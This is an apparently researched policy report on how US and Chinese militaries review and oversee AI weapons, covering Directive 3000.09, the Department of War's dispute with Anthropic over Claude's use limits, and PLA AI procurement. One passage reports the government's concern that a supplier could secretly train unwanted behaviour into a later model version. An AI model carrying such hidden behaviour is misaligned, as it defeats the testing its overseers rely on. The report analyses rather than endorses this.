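Lawyers must complete a preliminary legal review, in coordination with the department's general counsel, before the first review. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers could aim it only at military targets. The last question is probably the hardest for this munition. If the munition sometimes mistakes a bus for a tank, it might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful near a town.

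The Army then sends its request to the under secretary for policy. A working group with members from the legal, testing, AI and other offices helps the senior officials examine it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
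| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and procedures allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Correcting errors | The design minimises failures and their consequences | The Army can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

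All three officials must approve at each stage. Between stages, the Army tests the munition against decoys, jamming and other enemy countermeasures. The munition must attack only within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from its operator.

The directive requires the Army to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and lets the department decide what is acceptable.

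Approval covers the munition only as the officials reviewed it. If the Army later wants to use it against radar trucks or in cities, the munition may need two new reviews. The same applies if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which could become a problem for AI software that engineers retrain every few weeks.

### Exemptions and the waiver

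Besides semi-autonomous weapons, three groups skip the senior reviews:

- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, such as missiles
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by attacking only objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers

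The Navy's Phalanx gun, which automatically shoots down incoming missiles, is an example of the first group. All these weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

Targeting software that searches drone footage and ranks possible targets can be exempt from senior review as long as an officer makes the final selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised directive should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. There is a good case for this, because an officer who accepts a hundred of the software's suggestions in a day might exercise less judgment than a commander who carefully plans the launch of one autonomous munition.

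The deputy secretary can waive both senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries asks. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or set a time limit. But the waiver covers only those reviews. The duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgment are in other parts of the directive and still apply.

### Few public results

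The department publishes no list of the weapons it has reviewed, and no approval, refusal or waiver for a named system seems to be public. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, raised the possibility that the plan would force the department to decide whether to field lethal autonomous weapons.

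Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the reviews are. The officials may have rejected several weapons, or they may have reviewed very few, because an operator still selects the targets for most armed drones. The process might also be working well in secret. The military has legitimate reasons not to tell an enemy which weapons can still attack targets without a video link.

### Who checks the department

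Congress receives more information than the public does. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so if the department did revise it in September, the committees should know. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers. None of these laws gives the committees a vote on an individual weapon, though Congress can refuse to fund it.

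The department has had fewer staff to carry out its internal checks since 2025. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic weapons tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A cheap loitering munition might not count as a major programme, in which case the Army would test it without the office's approval of the plan.

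Hegseth also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, whose staffs help carry out legal reviews of weapons. A month earlier, Trump had fired the department's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. These officials can investigate almost anything in their departments, and on AI they have examined management as well as weapons. In November 2024, for example, the DoD Inspector General reported on the chief AI office's progress towards a plan for adopting AI.

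That office, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), is supposed to monitor AI in autonomous weapons, advise the secretary and issue guidance on testing. When the department created the office, its head reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary, a sign of the priority that the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes. In August 2025 the department placed the office under Emil Michael, who had become under secretary for research and engineering that May.

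The move may help engineers and AI specialists work together. But it puts the CDAO under one of the officials who approve new autonomous weapons, so the office is less independent when it advises on them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found problems with staffing and coordination in the CDAO's work on responsible AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026). It recommended that the CDAO define roles in its main discussion forum and decide how often the forum meets. The division responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

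Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' account of the audit, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The directive requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with that plan, so the delay matters for the senior reviews too. The GAO's findings are good evidence that the CDAO has too few people to help the reviewers, but they don't show that the reviewers have approved an unsafe weapon.

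### The push for speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to make the military an "AI-first" force. It relies mainly on "Pace-Setting Projects", which the CDAO says are meant to demonstrate faster execution. One project develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth argued in the strategy that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as its users intend. He also pressed AI suppliers to accept any lawful military use of their models, which contributed to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

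The strategy also provides for a board that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes, such as the senior reviews. The directive has its own waiver procedure, through the deputy secretary, and it isn't publicly clear whether the board could bypass that procedure.

Since then, Hegseth has reorganised the buying and use of drones:

- In July he created a manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the department's leadership, which Williams (2026) described in *Under new management*.
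- In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).
- In November he issued guidance meant to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons, the subject of Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).
- On 2 December, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command's organisers had received a series of deadlines.

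None of these steps is known to have removed the senior reviews. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt anyway, because they defend bases by shooting at objects. The pressure is more likely to affect the work before a review. A service with a deadline may run fewer tests, or argue that its new weapon is only a small change from an approved one.

Safety work can also save time. According to the GAO, the department argues for responsible AI on the grounds that troops adopt a system faster when they trust it. A munition that attacks the wrong vehicle in its first week of combat could set the programme back by years. Still, officials acknowledged in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the department doesn't always follow its guidelines closely when it builds weapons and other projects with AI.

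### Could a secretary simply drop the reviews?

The main criticism of the directive is that it is only policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and noted that it is valid for a limited period. A secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, and NSPM-11 already requires a rewrite. The memorandum also leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz highlight in their assessment.

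Defenders of the current system can answer that some limits are outside the secretary's control. The United States has ratified the Geneva Conventions, and a commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a crime under American law, whatever the weapon. Congress created the testing office by statute, so a secretary can shrink it but not abolish it. The law also requires realistic tests for major weapons programmes before full production.

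Hegseth could abolish the senior reviews despite these limits. He would have to notify the defence committees within 30 days, and Congress would have to pass a law or withhold money to bring the reviews back. Criminal law is a poor substitute for the reviews because prosecutors usually have to prove that somebody meant to do wrong. If a software error causes the Army's munition to destroy a school bus, prosecutors may be unable to convict anyone.

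The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to close this gap in June 2026. Its draft of the next defence authorisation act would put the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires, including supervision by an operator, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The department would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association reported that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

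The draft would still allow lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. A separate provision would forbid using either in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

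## The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle whether a company that sells the military an AI model can add its own limits on its use. In early 2026 the Department of War demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps Claude out of defence work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings on the designation.

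### A contract with two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department of War's chief AI office, worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms were looser than the public version's and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

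The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts or switch off a model running on military systems, so it had to trust the department to comply.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

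### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new term or be designated a supply chain risk. He also raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude endangered the military, while using the Act implied that the military could not do without it.

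Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

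On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, followed up with a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close here".

### What the designation does

Hegseth used two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code or defects in military computer systems. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Challenges under it must be filed directly with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,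 within 60 days of the notice, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

| | 2010 statute | 2018 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
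| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Beyond ending a contract, a designation blocks the department's contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence work, MeriTalk reported. An aircraft manufacturer could still use Claude to write software for an airline, but not on an Air Force contract. In March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts.

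Keeping the two kinds of work apart can be expensive, so a contractor may prefer to stop using Claude entirely. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors to assess that option.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The company's estimate includes the effect of Hegseth's ban on all dealings with military contractors, so the designation alone would probably cost less.

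### The department's argument

Hegseth's main argument is that, in a democracy, a software supplier shouldn't be able to forbid a military operation that the law allows and the commander in chief wants. Voters elect the president and Congress, but they didn't elect Amodei. Congress makes the laws, and military officers answer to both Congress and the president.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but he objected to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

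The department also had practical worries. Terms like "mass surveillance" aren't precisely defined, so somebody has to decide whether a particular operation counts. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. In the department's view, a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

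Michael also came to doubt whether he could rely on Anthropic after one of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the raid of 3 January 2026, in which American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the questions raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

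There is little evidence for the fear that Anthropic might interfere with the department's use of Claude. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. The government first warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but later told the California court that this wasn't its "true concern" and argued instead that the company might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a later version. Testing could miss such behaviour, so the risk is real, but it exists with every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect.

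### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". American agencies can already buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Going through such records for the whole population would once have taken far too many analysts. A model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone with little human labor. Each step might be legal, in which case a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this.

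Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare because it considered the model too unreliable. Amodei told the department that, based on Anthropic's training and testing, Claude could not currently do this safely, given the consequences of a mistake. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

The department can answer the reliability argument fairly well. It tests weapons itself, and under Directive 3000.09 senior officials could reject a weapon that relied on Claude. But Hegseth can rewrite the directive, so a supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" relies on some limits that the department can change.

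The surveillance argument is harder to answer, because testing cannot fix a gap in the law. A company also has the weakest claim to decide for everyone else on this issue, since Congress and the courts normally decide how far the government may watch its citizens. Anthropic can reply that it was only refusing to let its own product be used for surveillance, and that the government remained free to buy another.

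### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the administration complied, and employees and contractors kept using Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly.

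Lin's final ruling on 27 August was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She held that the 2010 statute targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The record contained no explanation of which milder measures the department had considered.

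Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. The department could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means. A few days later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The designation under the 2018 statute remained in place because Lin's ruling didn't cover it.

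On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. The majority held that Anthropic's lack of access to the current version didn't remove the risk, because the department would eventually need newer ones. It also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost.

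Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. All three judges are Republican appointees, so the panel did not divide along party lines.

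Henderson has the stronger argument. Every AI company shapes its model's behaviour through training, so under the majority's reading the statute could cover any supplier that builds in a limit the department dislikes. Her colleagues can fairly reply that Congress chose the words "any person" in 2018, after using "an adversary" in the earlier statute.

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one, but they conflict on free speech. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won the 2025 agreement. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he explained that the department acted only after the company refused a contract term. Lin stressed that the two limits had been in place for two years without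 any security complaint, and that talk of a designation began only after the dispute became public.

The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's final refusal was a public statement. The department's later behaviour is better evidence of its motive. Michael was still trying to sign a contract the day after the designation, and in April the NSA, which is part of the department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials who feared sabotage would have been unlikely to do either.

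On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. No decision on rehearing seems to have become public by early December. The designation under the 2018 statute therefore remains in force and keeps Claude off defence contracts. Lin's ruling protects the company's business with civilian agencies and its other dealings with military contractors. The Commerce Department had already withdrawn the June export-control order, a separate measure.

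### What other laboratories agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. The excerpts OpenAI published allow all lawful uses and bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced a further term prohibiting the deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company also said it would run the models only in the cloud and keep control of its technical safeguards.

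In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the department's business to a competitor. But his criticism has some basis in the weapons term, which adds little to existing policy because it would allow an autonomous weapon that had passed the reviews under Directive 3000.09. The surveillance term is closer to what Anthropic wanted, although its effect depends heavily on how the department interprets "deliberately".

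Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed in February to allow all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April. Its terms reportedly discourage domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but give Google no power to veto lawful operations. These companies could state a principle similar to Anthropic's because they left the final decision to the department. Some of their staff disagreed with that choice, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

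### Who could set the limits

The department had the most freedom to act. It could have let the contract end and bought another model, and no court has questioned its right to do so. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets it keep a supplier out of its contractors' defence work. It couldn't ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the part of Hegseth's post declaring such a ban. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

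Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within hours or days. Lin later held that eight of them, including the Treasury and the State Department, had broken the law by ending their use of Claude on his orders. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The dispute with the military also affected the leadership of CAISI, a civilian testing body. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April because he had worked at Anthropic.

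The courts decided only whether the government could punish Anthropic in this way. Neither court had the power to write a rule on whether Claude should guide weapons or sort through Americans' data.

Congress has the power to ban either use for every supplier, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude it. The Senate committee's draft defence act would address part of the argument over weapons. Congress made less use of the oversight powers it already had. The 2010 statute requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and the committees didn't ask for more information.

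Anthropic could refuse to sign, go to court and decide how to train its next model. A Chinese company would have far less room to refuse because of its legal duties to the state. But even a successful refusal limits only what the military does with Claude, because the department can give the same task to a competitor's model, where Anthropic's two limits don't apply.

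## How China's military commission directs and oversees AI

Decisions about military AI in China stay inside a chain of command that runs up to the Central Military Commission (CMC) and its chairman, Xi Jinping. Anthropic could sue the US Department of War, but a Chinese company would have much less chance of challenging the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in court, because China's Administrative Litigation Law stops judges from hearing suits over national defence and other acts of state. Much of what outsiders know about China's military AI decisions comes from the PLA's procurement notices.

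### The chairman and his departments

The constitution gives the CMC a "chairman responsibility system", in which the chairman decides and the other members advise him and carry out his decisions. He is formally responsible to the national legislature, but the constitution doesn't require him to report to it on his work, as it requires the State Council to do. No legislative committee questions Chinese generals in public about their weapons.

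In 2016 Xi reduced the CMC to seven members: himself, two vice chairmen, the defence minister and the heads of the bodies for joint staff work, political work and discipline. Xi is the only civilian in the military's top ranks, according to Brian Hart in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. The CMC has 15 departments, commissions and offices and a joint command centre below these seven members, according to *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026). Five of the 15 matter most for AI.

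| Body | Work that affects AI | What has happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff Department | Plans joint operations and training, and so shapes what commanders want from AI | The Party expelled its chief, Liu Zhenli, in September 2026 |
| Equipment Development Department | Oversees the development and purchase of weapons | Two former heads, Li Shangfu and Zhang Youxia, fell in the purges |
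| Science and Technology Commission | Steers defence research and looks for useful civilian technology | Liu Guozhi, its head until 2021, lost his place in the national academy of sciences in March 2026 |
| Political Work Department | Manages officers' careers and political education | The Party expelled its director, Miao Hua |
| Discipline Inspection Commission | Investigates corruption and disloyalty | Its head, Zhang Shengmin, became a CMC vice chairman in late 2025 |

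None of the five seems to have a published mandate to judge whether an AI system is safe.

Until 2016 a single General Armaments Department handled research, development and purchasing. War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on military affairs, describes the department as opaque and prone to corruption. Xi dissolved it and gave most of its work to the Equipment Development Department and a logistics department. Each service now runs its own purchasing programmes, and the Science and Technology Commission reports directly to the CMC. These changes made it harder for one department to control everything, but they didn't end the corruption.

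The CMC now commands most operations through five regional theatre commands rather than through the services. The navy might therefore buy a targeting tool that the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, would use in a war.

Each command and service has a commander and a political commissar of equal standing. The commissar makes sure officers follow the Party's line. This is a strong check on disobedient generals, but commissars have no particular training in detecting faulty algorithms.

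### The end of the Strategic Support Force

From the end of 2015 one organisation, the Strategic Support Force, ran the PLA's satellites, its cyber operations and much of its electronic warfare. Xi dissolved it on 19 April 2024 and put three new forces directly under the CMC:

- the Aerospace Force, which operates satellites and launches them
- the Cyberspace Force, which attacks and defends computer networks
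- the Information Support Force, which runs the networks that carry data between units

With the older Joint Logistics Support Force, they make up four support forces alongside the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force.

The Information Support Force is probably the most important of these for AI. Software that combines satellite images with a ship's radar needs data from several forces in compatible formats, and someone has to require those forces to share it. The break-up gave Xi more direct control but removed a commander who could settle disputes between the satellite and network specialists. Such disputes may now have to go to the CMC, which has only two members left.

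### One purchase, from requirement to trial

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related documents that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract suppliers. The documents include requests for software that can pick out submarines in underwater sound recordings.

A naval unit would start by writing the requirement, including which sounds the software must recognise and how often it may be wrong. It could then go straight to a supplier it trusts or publish a notice. Some public PLA notices only announce a planned purchase, while others ask for quotations or open a formal tender.

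Many PLA procurement notices require bidders to have operated for at least three years. For classified work, a company also needs a security clearance. The winner often has only three to six months to deliver, and the budget is usually small. Probasco and colleagues conclude that many of these purchases are experiments and that the PLA may not expect much from each one.

The trial comes next. A PLA regulation on equipment testing, in force since February 2022, sets out five stages for new equipment:

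1. Performance tests check it against its specifications.
2. Officials appraise the design.
3. Troops try it in conditions close to combat.
4. Officials approve it for service.
5. The PLA keeps assessing it after units receive it.

State media summarised this regulation, but the PLA doesn't seem to have published the full text. It isn't clear how many of these stages a cheap software prototype has to pass, or whether the PLA has special tests for AI. The third stage would matter most for the navy's software. A program trained on recordings from the South China Sea might perform badly in the colder water near Japan, and a submarine crew needs to know that before firing a torpedo.

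The PLA publishes some award notices, so outsiders may learn who won the contract. They usually can't find out whether the software worked or was installed on any submarine.

### What the purchasing records show

Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, have studied these records several times.

| What they examined | Period | Main finding on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 119 AI contracts | During the pandemic | 102 different suppliers; universities won 14% of contracts, compared with 3% in the United States |
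| 273 suppliers of AI equipment | Around 2020 | Most were private technology companies founded after 2010 |
| 2,857 AI award notices | 2023–24 | 1,560 winners, of which 338 won at least twice; 11 of the top 15 were state-owned firms or defence research institutes |
| More than 9,000 AI requests | 2023–24 | Mostly small budgets; often aimed at companies new to defence work |

The 273 suppliers come from CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, and the award notices from CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Their findings are compatible because they measure different things. Hundreds of young private companies can each win a contract or two while the old state firms win most often. The samples differ too much to show a trend, and CSET warned that the pandemic had disrupted the purchases in its sample of 119 contracts.

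The 9,000 requests are the best evidence of what the PLA wants AI to do. Many were for decision-support systems, which sort through information and suggest what a commander should do. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for tools to predict political unrest from news and social media, to track satellites, or to produce deepfakes using material in at least ten languages. One request sought portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet.

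Probasco and colleagues worry about software that analyzes foreign news to predict what other governments will do. If Chinese commanders came to rely on it, an error in the model could lead them to misinterpret an American signal meant to calm a crisis.

These records have large gaps. They include no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. The researchers also used a language model to help find and translate the documents, although people checked many of them against the Chinese originals. The requests are good evidence of what units wanted but weak evidence of what the PLA can do.

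### How military-civil fusion works

The big state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop this technology themselves, according to Probasco and colleagues, so the PLA looks to commercial companies. The policy for bringing them in is called military-civil fusion.

Since 2018 the CMC's Science and Technology Commission has run rapid response groups that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. The groups have been active in cities such as Shenzhen, Xi'an and Chongqing. An officer in Shenzhen might, for example, see a drone company's new navigation software and introduce the company to a unit that needs it, long before a formal tender. Asia Society finds signs that the groups have kept working through the purges, and argues that they let the PLA track frontier AI and send its own assessments up to the leadership.

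Companies have reasons to cooperate with the military. A military contract brings revenue and a powerful customer, and many of the suppliers described in *Harnessed Lightning* had received capital, equipment, staff or information from the state, directly or indirectly.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires companies and other organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, including that of the PLA's intelligence bodies. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property once it declares a mobilisation. Neither law seems to require a company to bid for an ordinary PLA contract in peacetime. But a company that openly refused to help the PLA would be taking a serious risk, because the Party influences its licences, its loans and sometimes its management.

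#### Friction

Still, the three-year rule shuts out many start-ups, which works against the policy's aim of finding new technology. Small contracts may not be worth the paperwork, and a company that becomes known as a military supplier risks American sanctions that could cut it off from advanced chips. State firms and defence institutes already have clearances and contacts, which may help explain why they still lead in announced contract awards.

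Corruption is another obstacle for start-ups, because a good product does little to win a contract if a competitor has bribed the buyer. Li Shangfu ran the Equipment Development Department before he became defence minister, and investigators later accused him of polluting the military equipment sector.

#### Open models

The PLA can avoid some of this friction by downloading a model. Some of the notices asked suppliers to deploy DeepSeek's language models, whose weights are public. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so a strict three-year rule would have barred it from bidding, but another company can install its models. The licence for the main models DeepSeek released in 2024 prohibited military use, a broader restriction than either of Anthropic's two limits. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have enforced it, and released its 2025 models under a standard open-source licence without that restriction.

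Foreign companies can't rely on licences to prevent military use of their models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open-weight model Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

Open models do not free the PLA from foreign hardware. Probasco and colleagues also found requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.

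### What China has said about limits

China's main public statement on military AI is a position paper it submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021. The paper calls on countries not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It says that weapons should stay under human control, that people should be able to stop them at any time, and that humans bear the final responsibility. It also says that armed forces should avoid immature technology that could do serious harm.

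Beijing addressed AI again in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. According to Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, the white paper's position is that AI, like outer space and cyberspace, needs international rules that the major powers help to write. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, calls China's approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one.

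China has asked for international rules on military AI, but the Chinese papers describe how countries in general should behave and don't assign duties to any PLA office. The American directive is more specific about the country's own forces. It names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists what they have to check.

China appears to have no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The CMC may well have secret rules, because it leaves many of its regulations unpublished, but foreign governments and Chinese citizens can't check whether such rules exist.

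#### Which autonomous weapons China would ban

In 2018 China said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. A paper it submitted to UN talks in 2022 divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has these features:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
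- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and goes beyond what people expected of it.

Analysts generally understand China's definition to cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. It therefore wouldn't cover the American loitering munition that attacks tanks by itself when the enemy jams its video link. That munition is lethal, and nobody may be able to call it back once the link is gone, but it targets only tanks and doesn't change its own behaviour.

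The definition would ban almost no weapons that an army would want. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, and few generals would buy a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might change its behavior through learning.

The rule for acceptable weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them. Read literally, this is stricter than the American directive, which allows a weapon to fight without a link within set limits of time and area. The munition with the jammed link would probably violate the Chinese rule. But the paper is a negotiating position, and China hasn't shown whether or how it applies the rule to its own weapons.

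China is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of every new weapon. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own published policy. China doesn't seem to have published how it conducts its reviews or who carries them out.

### Doubts among China's military writers

The Party wants an "intelligentised" army, one that uses AI throughout its operations. Chinese military writers generally support this goal, but many doubt that the technology is ready. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Their writers complained of poor data, vulnerable networks and a lack of realistic testing, and some feared that commanders would trust systems they didn't understand.

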